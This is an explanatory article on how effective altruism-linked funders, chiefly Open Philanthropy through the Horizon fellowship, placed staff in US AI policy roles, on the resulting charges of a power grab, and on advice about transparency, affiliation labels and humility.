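# Effective altruists in AI policy: the charge of power-seeking and the advice on how to respond

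## Effective altruism, FTX and the outside funding of policy staff

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. It grew during the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities, and its causes include malaria prevention and farm animal welfare (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). Part of the movement now prioritises catastrophic risk from AI, and its network has helped to staff the Washington offices and think tanks that shape AI policy. Critics have called this a bid for power since 2023, and in September 2026 the Trump administration attacked the movement by name. Much of the dispute is about Washington fellowships in which an outside organisation pays the fellow's salary, a practice older than EA.

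The turn to AI came from longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. Longtermists reason that because a very large number of people may yet live, even a small cut in the chance of human extinction can outweigh a great deal of good done today. Many of them came to see advanced AI as one of the likelier causes of extinction. Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-linked funder, paid for work based on this argument. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of its funds, and it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. "EA-linked" describes where an organisation's money, founders or staff came from, and people who work for such an organisation may hold none of the movement's views.

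Open Philanthropy explained its interest in government jobs in *Technology Policy Fellowship*, a 2022 call for applicants. The organization ranked the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology among its top priorities, expected US policy to shape both technologies, and thought fellowships were a good way for people to try out policy work. A fellow in Congress would research technology questions, brief members, prepare hearings and draft legislation. The fellowship was full-time, with a stipend of $105,000 a year plus benefits.

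### FTX and the movement's name

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was effective altruism's most famous donor. He said he was getting rich to give the money away. FTX's philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, hired from the movement and made grants for AI safety and biosecurity.

Bankman-Fried also made roughly $40 million in disclosed political contributions in the 2022 cycle, most of it for Democrats. He largely financed Protect Our Future, a political action committee whose stated cause was pandemic preparedness. It spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate from the effective altruism community, in a Democratic primary in Oregon. Flynn lost by a wide margin.

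FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Customers' deposits had paid for part of his political giving. Outsiders now had reason to ask where any large EA-linked gift came from, and to discount a donor's talk of doing good. The election spending gave them more reason for suspicion, because Bankman-Fried had been lobbying Congress over crypto regulation while his committee talked about pandemics. Open Philanthropy's money came from a different fortune and had no part in the fraud. But POLITICO's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), which described the funder's reach, introduced effective altruism to readers as the movement Bankman-Fried had made famous.

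### How a placement works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that started in 2022 with Open Philanthropy's support, runs the fellowship at the centre of the dispute. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a repost of Horizon's own announcement, gives the fellowship's current terms.

Horizon pays salaries of $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows, and at least $190,000 to senior fellows, a new level for people with about twelve years' experience. Everyone receives a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits. Horizon also selects the fellows, using written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. From January to March, fellows train part-time in how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers, finishing with a weekend in Washington.

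During matching, fellows decide which offices to pursue, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and coaches them for interviews. The office decides whether to take them, and most fellows receive more than one offer. The host then supervises and directs all of their work. A first term lasts six months for junior fellows, who may go only to think tanks, and twelve months for everyone else, with the possibility of a second term.

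Horizon decides who enters the pool, what they learn beforehand and, to some extent, which hiring managers they meet, but it does not send anyone to a particular senator.

Fellows stop receiving the fellowship salary when their term ends. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government, including at the State Department and the Department of War. Much of a placement's effect may come during these later jobs, when the public pays the salary and the tie to the original sponsor is harder to see.

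### Which rules apply where

POLITICO reported that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in federal agencies, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later repeated the claim. The text of the Act does not support the claim about Capitol Hill.

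The Act lets the head of a "Federal agency" bring in an employee of an eligible outside organisation for a limited time. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* defines that term to cover executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a short list of legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. Congressional committees and the offices of senators and representatives are not on the list. The Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is not much like the bodies listed, and both chambers have their own rules for fellows paid by outside organisations.

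The Act does provide a route into the executive branch, with conditions. The regulations, in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), require the host agency to certify that one of the nonprofit's principal functions is to provide advisory, research, educational or similar services to governments or universities. The agency, the nonprofit and the employee sign a written agreement. The assignment may last two years, and two more if the parties agree, and either organisation can end it at any time. The employee must have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the nonprofit. This requirement is an awkward fit for a fellow whose Horizon salary begins with the placement. Horizon's announcement does not name the legal authority under which its executive-branch fellows serve.

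Members of the House may not supplement their official budgets from private sources, and free labour counts as a supplement. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) makes an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. Members may choose their fellows, but they may not raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices. A fellow's duties should not benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly. In one of the manual's examples, a scientist on a drug company's payroll may spend a year with the Science Committee if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. The committee admits that House rules are technically unenforceable against people who are not House employees.

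Senate rules also require disclosure. Under Rule 41, in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, a full-time fellow who stays more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If the outside pay lasts more than four weeks, the fellow's supervisor must report its source and amount at the start, every quarter and at the end. The senator must also decide whether the programme chiefly educates the fellow or gets the office's work done, according to a guide for administrators from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021). A fellow who drafts bills all day is doing some of both, and the senator who judges the balance benefits from the fellow's work.

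Compliance has been poor. In *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) compared Senate files with the alumni directory of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has run fellowships since 1973. The directory listed 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018. Only 42% of those fellows had submitted at least one of the two required forms, and 30% had submitted both. The House had no disclosure requirement. These figures predate Horizon, so they are not evidence about its fellows. But POGO also found that fellowship organisations do not have to disclose their own funders, so a correct Senate form for a Horizon fellow could name Horizon and omit Open Philanthropy.

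### Horizon's origin, money and rules

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. While recruiting there, he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy for *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had few programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship on a trial basis, since Zwetsloot had no nonprofit of his own. He says he ran it independently from the beginning. After one cycle, the fellowship became a separate organisation.

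Open Philanthropy recommended the first $2.9 million (exactly $2,869,940) for the 2022 cohort of what was still its own fellowship, so the Washington Examiner is slightly wrong to call it Horizon's seed funding. Horizon also received launch grants. The $2.9 million went to the fellows, some of their hosts and the programme's costs. Ten of the fifteen fellows worked at think tanks and other nonprofits, three in executive agencies and two in the Senate, one of them with Senator Martin Heinrich.

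The later sums are much larger. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile that draws on tax filings, shows $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that, about 39%, in 2023. More than half of the total came through the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard's charitable programme, which pass on gifts from donors the profile does not identify. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its donors span the ideological spectrum, which may well be true, but the filings are not enough to confirm it.

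Horizon's stated rules are meant to keep donors from influencing its work. It takes no policy positions and says it will refuse money from prospective donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Zwetsloot told POLITICO that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Its placements are consistent with a nonpartisan programme. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken Horizon fellows.

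But a programme can attract like-minded people without testing anyone's beliefs. Open Philanthropy's 2022 call sought applicants with an interest, experience or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society. The movement's website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks. People who find a job through such a listing are more likely than most to worry about those risks.

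### Older fellowships, and where Horizon differs

Congress has good reason to welcome experts it doesn't have to pay. According to a Brookings Institution count that POGO cites, House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015, and outside sponsors have long filled some of the gap. AAAS works with more than 30 partner organisations, which choose and pay their own fellows while AAAS helps to place them. Despite its criticism, POGO was itself paying for two congressional fellows.

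TechCongress, a programme for technologists, looks the most like Horizon. Its fellows also meet several congressional offices before picking one, as TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* describes for the 2022 class. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the 130 fellows it has placed (27%) became congressional staff. Horizon's figure is 90%, but it counts any full-time job in policy or government.

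The worry about conflicts of interest also predates Horizon. In 2016 the American Nuclear Society paid $60,000 to a fellow on the Senate energy committee who worked on an energy bill the society had endorsed. POGO considered this an apparent breach of Senate rules, while the society said it kept its fellows at arm's length. The committee later hired the fellow.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, is a closer precedent for a single rich donor funding policy staff. His philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, helped pay for staff in the White House science office early in the Biden administration. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told POLITICO that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook".

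Horizon differs mostly in how concentrated its funding is. The nuclear society was one sponsor among dozens in the AAAS scheme, whereas a single couple's philanthropy incubated Horizon and remains its largest identified source of money. That philanthropy has a definite view of the subject many of the fellows work on, and it also funds several of the think tanks that advise the same offices. Horizon now makes grants as well. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, from another grants database, Impala, lists $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress's foundation and $150,000 to AAAS, the two programmes that Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy's spokesman named when POLITICO asked them about conflicts of interest.

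## How the placements came to be seen as a power grab

Brendan Bordelon, who covered technology lobbying for POLITICO, started the argument with an article on 13 October 2023 about a "billionaire-backed network". He reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Senate was just starting to consider AI rules, and Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had begun listening sessions with technology executives a few weeks earlier. Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled a plan to license AI developers, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI.

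Bordelon also found fellows at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. He worked from Horizon's published biographies, fellowship documents and interviews with ethics watchdogs, AI researchers and the organisations involved. These sources showed where the fellows worked and whose money paid them, but he gave no example of Open Philanthropy telling a fellow what to do.

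Later accounts were harsher. Four days later, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", and ended with a warning about commercial motives. By the end of December, Bordelon had quoted an unnamed biosecurity researcher who called the EA-linked funders "an epic infiltration", a phrase that VentureBeat repeated in January 2024.

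### The funders' ties to AI companies

Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest. "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress," he said, calling this a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner later reprinted the quote.

Open Philanthropy had ties to the AI industry. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, so the gift bought no shares, but Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board. His wife, Daniela Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era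 AI policy* (2026).

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, stressed to POLITICO that Horizon was separate from the funder and pointed to similar fellowships, such as those of AAAS and TechCongress. The separation was less complete at the start. Open Philanthropy told applicants on its page for the original programme that a second term would require its own agreement as well as the fellow's and the host's. A sponsor that can block renewal has some influence over a fellow, even if it never uses that power. But Horizon had taken over the programme by the time POLITICO published.

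Stretton was right that a conflict existed. Ethics rules define a conflict by a person's position, whatever their motives, and Moskovitz, who owned part of Anthropic, was helping to pay people close to the drafting of AI law. But calling the sponsor "the AI industry" was an exaggeration. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, and Open Philanthropy had been making grants on AI risk for years before Anthropic existed. Profit is therefore a poor explanation of why the programme began, though it could have affected what the funder wanted later.

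Stretton's phrase better fits an arrangement Bordelon described that December. According to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, which retold his story, Microsoft and Google were indirectly paying for congressional AI fellows by supporting AAAS. Both companies had products that the new rules might cover.

In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. The Washington Examiner reported that he did so to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He could no longer profit personally from those shares, but his charity would still have more to give away when Anthropic did well.

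### Was any of it secret?

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure of who was paying the fellows. Later critics went further and called the placements secret.

Much of the programme was public. Open Philanthropy advertised it on the effective altruism movement's online forum, with the funder's name in the title. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022), a public grant page, gives the amount and lists all fifteen members of the first cohort with their hosts, including the one at a Senate Commerce subcommittee.

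But few lobbyists or constituents who met a Senate aide would have thought to search a foundation's grants database for the aide's name. The Senate's disclosure forms would not have helped, since they name the fellowship organisation but not its funder. Skaggs's remedy would address that gap and place very little burden on the programmes.

Bordelon had a more awkward example from RAND, a policy research organisation that advises the federal government and had taken Horizon fellows. Jeff Alstott, who directs RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy, had asked that a proposal to license advanced AI be kept off the public internet. Think tanks often share drafts privately, and Alstott also argued for his ideas publicly, advising a Senate subcommittee in September 2023 in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). Still, companies and critics cannot respond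 to a licensing plan they have not seen. His request is better evidence of concealment than anything in the fellowship, although it concerned a think tank's proposal and not a Horizon placement.

### Selection by belief

POLITICO cited a fellowship document from August 2022 in which the organisers said they were looking for people who shared Open Philanthropy's interests. In the same document, they promised ideological diversity. Zwetsloot denied that Horizon screens applicants for their beliefs.

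The organisers' recruiting posts partly support the charge. When Open Philanthropy announced the fellowship's first cohort in 2021, it said it wanted to enlarge the community working where US policy met its "longtermism-motivated work". The first quality it looked for was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". Applicants had to explain in writing how their plans fitted the funder's goals. When asked how the fellowship would differ from TechCongress and AAAS, Open Philanthropy said it particularly wanted fellows who shared its focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies.

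A year later, Open Philanthropy (2022) softened the wording in its call for the second cohort. It dropped the word "longtermist" and asked for alignment with its priorities "in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks", though alignment was still the first criterion. Those placements were due to begin in early or mid-2023, so some of the fellows Bordelon found in the Senate that October had probably applied under this call.

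Zwetsloot's denial may well be accurate for the programme Horizon has run since. For the first two rounds of recruitment, the evidence supports the critics on one point, that the organisers selected for shared priorities. But they did not require applicants to agree on policy. Applicants wrote a short essay on one policy, of their own choosing, that the government should pursue. Someone can think AI might cause a catastrophe and still oppose licensing. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows disagree about effective altruism and export controls, and some fellows have published essays attacking the apocalyptic arguments and warning against heavy regulation.

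Horizon's funders, too, came from more than one camp. By late 2023 they also included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

### Crowding out present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian told POLITICO that they had a different fear: a well-funded campaign about distant catastrophes would draw Congress away from harms that AI systems were already causing, such as biased decisions about jobs, loans and policing. Legislators have limited time for AI, and the aides who arrange their briefings influence how they use it. Critics added that technology companies would find a focus on speculative risks easier to accept than rules on the products they were already selling.

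Ian Bremmer, head of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, gave VentureBeat a version of the argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. Once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, he said, "every other kind of risk pales into insignificance." Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, considered both effective altruism and its pro-acceleration opponents a distraction from real problems. He insisted that RAND was a poor place to push an ideology.

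Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, disputed how much influence the movement had. He told VentureBeat that officials had been working on AI safety long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that anyone who thought those officials were being duped was wrong. Zwetsloot replied that fellows and their hosts set the agenda. His examples included work on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa. One early fellow helped run the federal programme that sent out free COVID tests and masks.

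There is little sign that existential risk displaced everything else. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two weeks after the POLITICO article, had long sections on civil rights, workers and privacy alongside its section on safety. Congress passed no general AI law in 2023 or 2024, so neither agenda prevailed there. Raji and Venkatasubramanian could still be right about hearings and staff time, but those are much harder to measure, and nobody has done so.

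### RAND and the Biden order

In his next major story, in mid-December 2023, Bordelon turned from junior staff to a presidential order, reporting that RAND had played a key role in drafting it. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarised the report and stressed RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy.

Section 4 of the order required companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. According to POLITICO, a senior RAND information scientist and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in this section. RAND's spokesman described a smaller contribution, consisting of initial recommendations for some provisions. But the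 Washington Examiner later reported that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had played a part in new export controls and in "a key executive action" due the following week.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million in 2023 for work on the potential risks of advanced AI, according to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. RAND's help with the order and its funding for work on the same subject are both well documented, but neither the grants nor the drafts show that Open Philanthropy asked for any of the order's provisions.

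An AI researcher told POLITICO that RAND's part in the drafting might be a problem because it had recommended key provisions in the first place. The researcher said this made RAND an "influence operation", and that it would have been a "technical assistance operation" if it had only helped officials write down their own priorities. Liberty Nation, a conservative commentary site, quoted the passage. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, since governments consult think tanks partly to get ideas they have not had. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said it existed to research the critical topics of the day and share the results.

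The order's reporting threshold also weakens the financial version of the charge. It was set above the computing power used for any model then known, so the first companies to reach it were likely to be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their closest rivals, while a small start-up would have had nothing to report. Critics answered that reporting could be a first step towards licensing, which might protect the incumbents, but Section 4 itself put the burden on those incumbents. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

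### Senator Cruz's letters

In July 2024, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened a congressional inquiry based on the press reports. He wrote to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department, asking them to identify staff they had brought in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported the letters a week later, and the committee announced them in *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*.

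Cruz noted that agencies had completed every action due within 180 days of the Biden order, yet had hired only 150 people into AI roles. In his letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he offered a guess that outside-funded fellows might account for the difference, but acknowledged that agencies could also have given the work to existing employees. His point about oversight was stronger. Agencies do not have to report the fellows' assignments to the Office of Personnel Management, so Congress cannot easily find out how many there are.

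Later in the same letter he was much more certain. He cited a New York Post article to say that Moskovitz was paying "his fellows" at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. He then concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside. His two main examples were the philanthropy of Moskovitz and of Eric Schmidt, who had left Google. Both men had money in technology, but neither example involved a company paying for a government employee.

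In September Cruz wrote to Matheny at RAND, claiming that the Biden order captured "all six" of the policy recommendations in Alstott's Senate testimony. His footnote cites the testimony and the whole order but doesn't list the six or match them to provisions. Even if all six matched, that wouldn't show that the White House took them from RAND, since Alstott testified about six weeks before the signing, when the drafting was presumably well advanced. POLITICO's account of the written drafts is better evidence of RAND's influence.

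The letter to Matheny also had errors. Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has never been the charitable arm of either. He also described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. Matheny had left the trust at the end of 2023, according to VentureBeat.

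Cruz's complaint partly contradicted the one POLITICO's academic sources had made. He treated AI safety standards as a cover for censoring conservatives and dismissed "algorithmic discrimination" as an alarmist phrase. Venkatasubramanian, who had spent his time in the White House working against algorithmic discrimination, feared that effective altruists would push the subject aside. The two men agreed mainly that private money had too much influence over AI policy.

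By the end of the year Cruz was also targeting foreign organisations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) announced that he had asked the Justice Department to look into them, and named the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that had co-hosted a conference in San Francisco, lobbied American officials and submitted comments on policy. Cruz wanted to know whether it should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires disclosure from people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal. The activities he listed were mostly public, and his letter requested an investigation but did not establish that anyone had broken the law.

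### The Washington Examiner's investigations

The Washington Examiner took up the story in 2025, when Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. It counted more Horizon placements with Republicans in Congress than with Democrats, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a Biden-era scheme. The article focused more on export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips to China that many effective altruists support.

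Horizon wrote in its profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee that she had worked on "supporting export controls". Another fellow had researched the controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow while his office was drafting letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying top chips. His office did not reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

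These cases confirm that fellows worked on subjects their sponsor's network cared about. They are weak evidence that fellows influenced the result, because national security hawks also wanted export controls, and Banks, given his views on China, needed no fellow to persuade him. A fellow could provide the technical knowledge to turn a general position into a workable bill. Providing that knowledge is a form of power, and it is also help that congressional offices say they need.

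In April 2026 the newspaper published documents about Matheny that it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny had founded CSET at Georgetown before he joined the Biden White House in March 2021. At the White House he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, to help with AI policy. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding. Buchanan later became one of the main architects of the chip export controls, which Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep.

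On paper, this is the closest link anyone has drawn between the funder's money and a major policy. Unlike with a Horizon placement, taxpayers covered the cost of Buchanan's White House work, because the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for his salary and benefits. Open Philanthropy had paid for the institution where he built his expertise and where Matheny came to know his work. The link to Anthropic is even less direct, running from Moskovitz's investment through his foundation and a university to a policy that the company publicly defended several years later.

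The Washington Examiner conceded that these ties did not mean CSET or its donors had dictated anyone's opinions, and that donors often choose people who already agree with them. Buchanan said that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts.

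## Why influence arouses suspicion, and what advisers recommend

Ben Buchanan says he answered only to the president and senior White House staff. That may well be true, but hardly anyone outside the White House could check. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, based an argument on this difficulty in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), a personal post addressed to his own field. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so a person who is unselfish and right about what needs doing can still meet it.

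Ngo gave six examples. People in AI safety try to raise a lot of money, to gain influence inside governments and companies, and to control how AI systems get their values. When they hand out jobs and grants, they favour people who worry about AI risk. They try to prevent the release of some research and of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also recruit students, some still in high school. The Washington fellowships fit at least two of these examples, since they put people inside government and, in the first two rounds, the organisers chose applicants partly for shared priorities.

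Ngo conceded that nobody gets anything done without seeking some power, but he thought AI safety went further than most advocacy groups, for three reasons. Its members tend to judge actions by their results, and gaining power is an obvious step for someone who reasons backwards from a desired result. People who think in terms of duty or character may find that step distasteful. Many in the field expect the rest of the world to act too late, which makes a central plan seem necessary. The community also concentrates on elites with similar motives, which Ngo put down to its youth, its abstract subject and the people who started it. He offered no comparison with the gun lobby or the climate movement, so his claim that AI safety goes further than most is an insider's impression, though the rest of his argument hardly depends on that claim.

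An outsider watching someone take a Senate job faces a problem of evidence. A sincere altruist would want the job and would say it was for the public good. So would an ambitious operator. Because both would say it, the statement tells the outsider almost nothing about which of them is speaking. The effect on the balance of power is easier to see, and Ngo observed that people often judge by that effect even when the arguments for a policy are good. He considered this a useful habit, since people who want power often find their justifications afterwards. Among the results he listed were attacks on billionaire philanthropy, "conspiratorial" journalism about AI safety, and a movement for open-source AI that wants development to go faster. (He also warned against overrating bad publicity.)

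This habit of suspicion is crude, because it treats an honest person who is good at politics much like a dishonest one. But if talk is uninformative because anyone can produce it, people might be reassured by actions that someone seeking power would avoid, such as letting someone else make a decision or telling an opponent something damaging to oneself. Advisers should therefore recommend responses to suspicion that require some sacrifice.

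Ngo expected that people who took advanced AI seriously early could turn money, time and contacts into much more power later, if AI kept growing in importance. But Ngo also expected people who are extremely good at power struggles to join in once control over AI was seen as worth having, which would make any strategy that relies on winning those struggles harder to carry out.

### Transparency

Skaggs wanted the public to know who was paying the fellows. Ngo gave broader advice in an interview for *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, a summary of conversations with 17 AI safety experts. He thought the field should earn legitimacy by being open and by explaining the risks clearly to the public. For someone in a policy job, that means disclosing past affiliations and policy aims as well as funders, so that listeners can take the speaker's interests into account. For example, a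 legislative director who knows that a fellow's sponsor also funds the think tanks the fellow often quotes can consult a think tank with other funding.

Coefficient Giving publishes a list of its grants, which people use to check claims about its funding. In November 2025, a commenter on *Samin's shortform*, a series of short posts by Mikhail Samin on the effective altruism movement's forum, claimed that the funder had sponsored WelcomeFest, a political conference. Another commenter searched for evidence, including in the list of grants, and found none. The first commenter then admitted misremembering. The funder had sponsored a different conference, Abundance 2025.

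Horizon's tax filings reveal less, because much of its grant money came through charities that do not name the original donors. fundsforNGOs, a website for grant-seekers, reports that Horizon accepts no government or corporate funding. A tax form that Horizon signed in September 2023, reproduced by Siviq, lists three voting board members, one of them independent. According to the form, Horizon provides its conflict-of-interest policy and accounts on request. A list of donors would also miss some ties. For example, Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner.

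Critics can use what an organisation discloses. Bordelon relied partly on Horizon's own website, and he might have taken longer to notice a more secretive programme. Disclosure is believable because it exposes an organisation to such criticism.

Policy aims are harder to disclose than funders, because there is no form for reporting them. One commenter on the interview summary complained that some advocates were so anxious to sound normal that they gave a misleading picture of the risks. For example, the commenter said, they would alarm officials about AI-made bioweapons without believing that this was the most likely danger. The commenter wanted them to talk plainly about AI systems escaping human control, even if it sounded like science fiction. An official who later learns that an adviser was really worried about something else has good reason to distrust the rest of the advice.

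### The effective altruism label

After FTX collapsed, many people who had happily called themselves effective altruists switched to "EA adjacent" or dropped the subject. Claiming the label has since become riskier. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quoted the Department of War's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and cited a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left. A fellow who claims the label in a Republican office therefore gives her colleagues reason to think she leans left too.

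A commenter beneath *EA adjacency as FTX trauma* defended keeping a distance from effective altruism with a baseball analogy. Listeners discount a declared Yankees fan's prediction that the Yankees will win the World Series, but would take it more seriously from someone who merely followed the sport. Other people avoid the label because calling oneself both effective and altruistic sounds conceited, or because they accept only some of the movement's ideas.

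In *On Owning Our EA Affiliation*, Pham (2024) takes the opposite view, that speaking openly about the connection does good in the world and helps people's careers, although some individuals may have legitimate reasons not to. Andy Masley, who helped build the movement's network in Washington, wants people to defend the ideas without vouching for anyone who holds them. In *3 thoughts on effective altruist comms*, Masley (2026) points out that one can explain why capitalism is useful without asking readers to trust capitalists. This approach works well for a writer but helps a Senate aide much less, because critics ask who recruited her, who pays her and whom she knows.

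The baseball comparison can also support disclosure. If listeners would discount a forecast once they knew the speaker's loyalties, a speaker who stays silent about them prevents that correction. But the label "effective altruist" is a poor guide to how much to discount, since some people on EA-linked salaries reject the movement's views on AI. A fellow can honestly decline the label if she volunteers who funds her, where she has worked and what she thinks the government should do. She is concealing those facts if she drops the label so that nobody will ask about them.

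### Humility

Ngo later added a paragraph to his 2024 post with what he thought might be its most important practical lesson. He wrote that people who believe it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well will try to control others, because others might be unreasonable enough to spoil the plan. This provokes resistance, which makes the planners more worried, so they seek more control and provoke more resistance. He advised people to make contributions that will help if the wider world cooperates, and to stop looking for a plan that would be enough without that cooperation.

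The advice depends on Ngo's forecast that more and more people would become worried as AI systems improved, so the field could count on future allies. Someone who expects officials to become worried too late will think it reckless to leave the matter to them. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, offers a different reason for giving up on a final plan. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, he treats safety as work that institutions never finish.

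Ngo also concluded that, if events will teach officials about AI risk anyway, those hiring them should care less about whether they are concerned today and more about whether they are competent and can handle confusing, stressful situations. Horizon's stated policy of not screening for beliefs fits this advice, but it has annoyed some of its likely supporters. Samin warned donors in late 2025 that many of them had not yet realised Horizon's people were not "x-risk-pilled", meaning convinced that existential risk deserves priority. Another forum member had reviewed Horizon and estimated a 55% probability that it was harmful overall.

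One commenter replied that Horizon had never claimed such a focus, and that it would be deceitful to act on one while hiding it. A sceptical commenter had written to Horizon for clarification and received no answer, but admitted that the question made the desired reply so obvious that a "yes" would have proved little. These are a handful of forum comments, and the complaints may not be typical. Still, these donors suspected Horizon of neglecting the same movement agenda that POLITICO's sources suspected it of serving.

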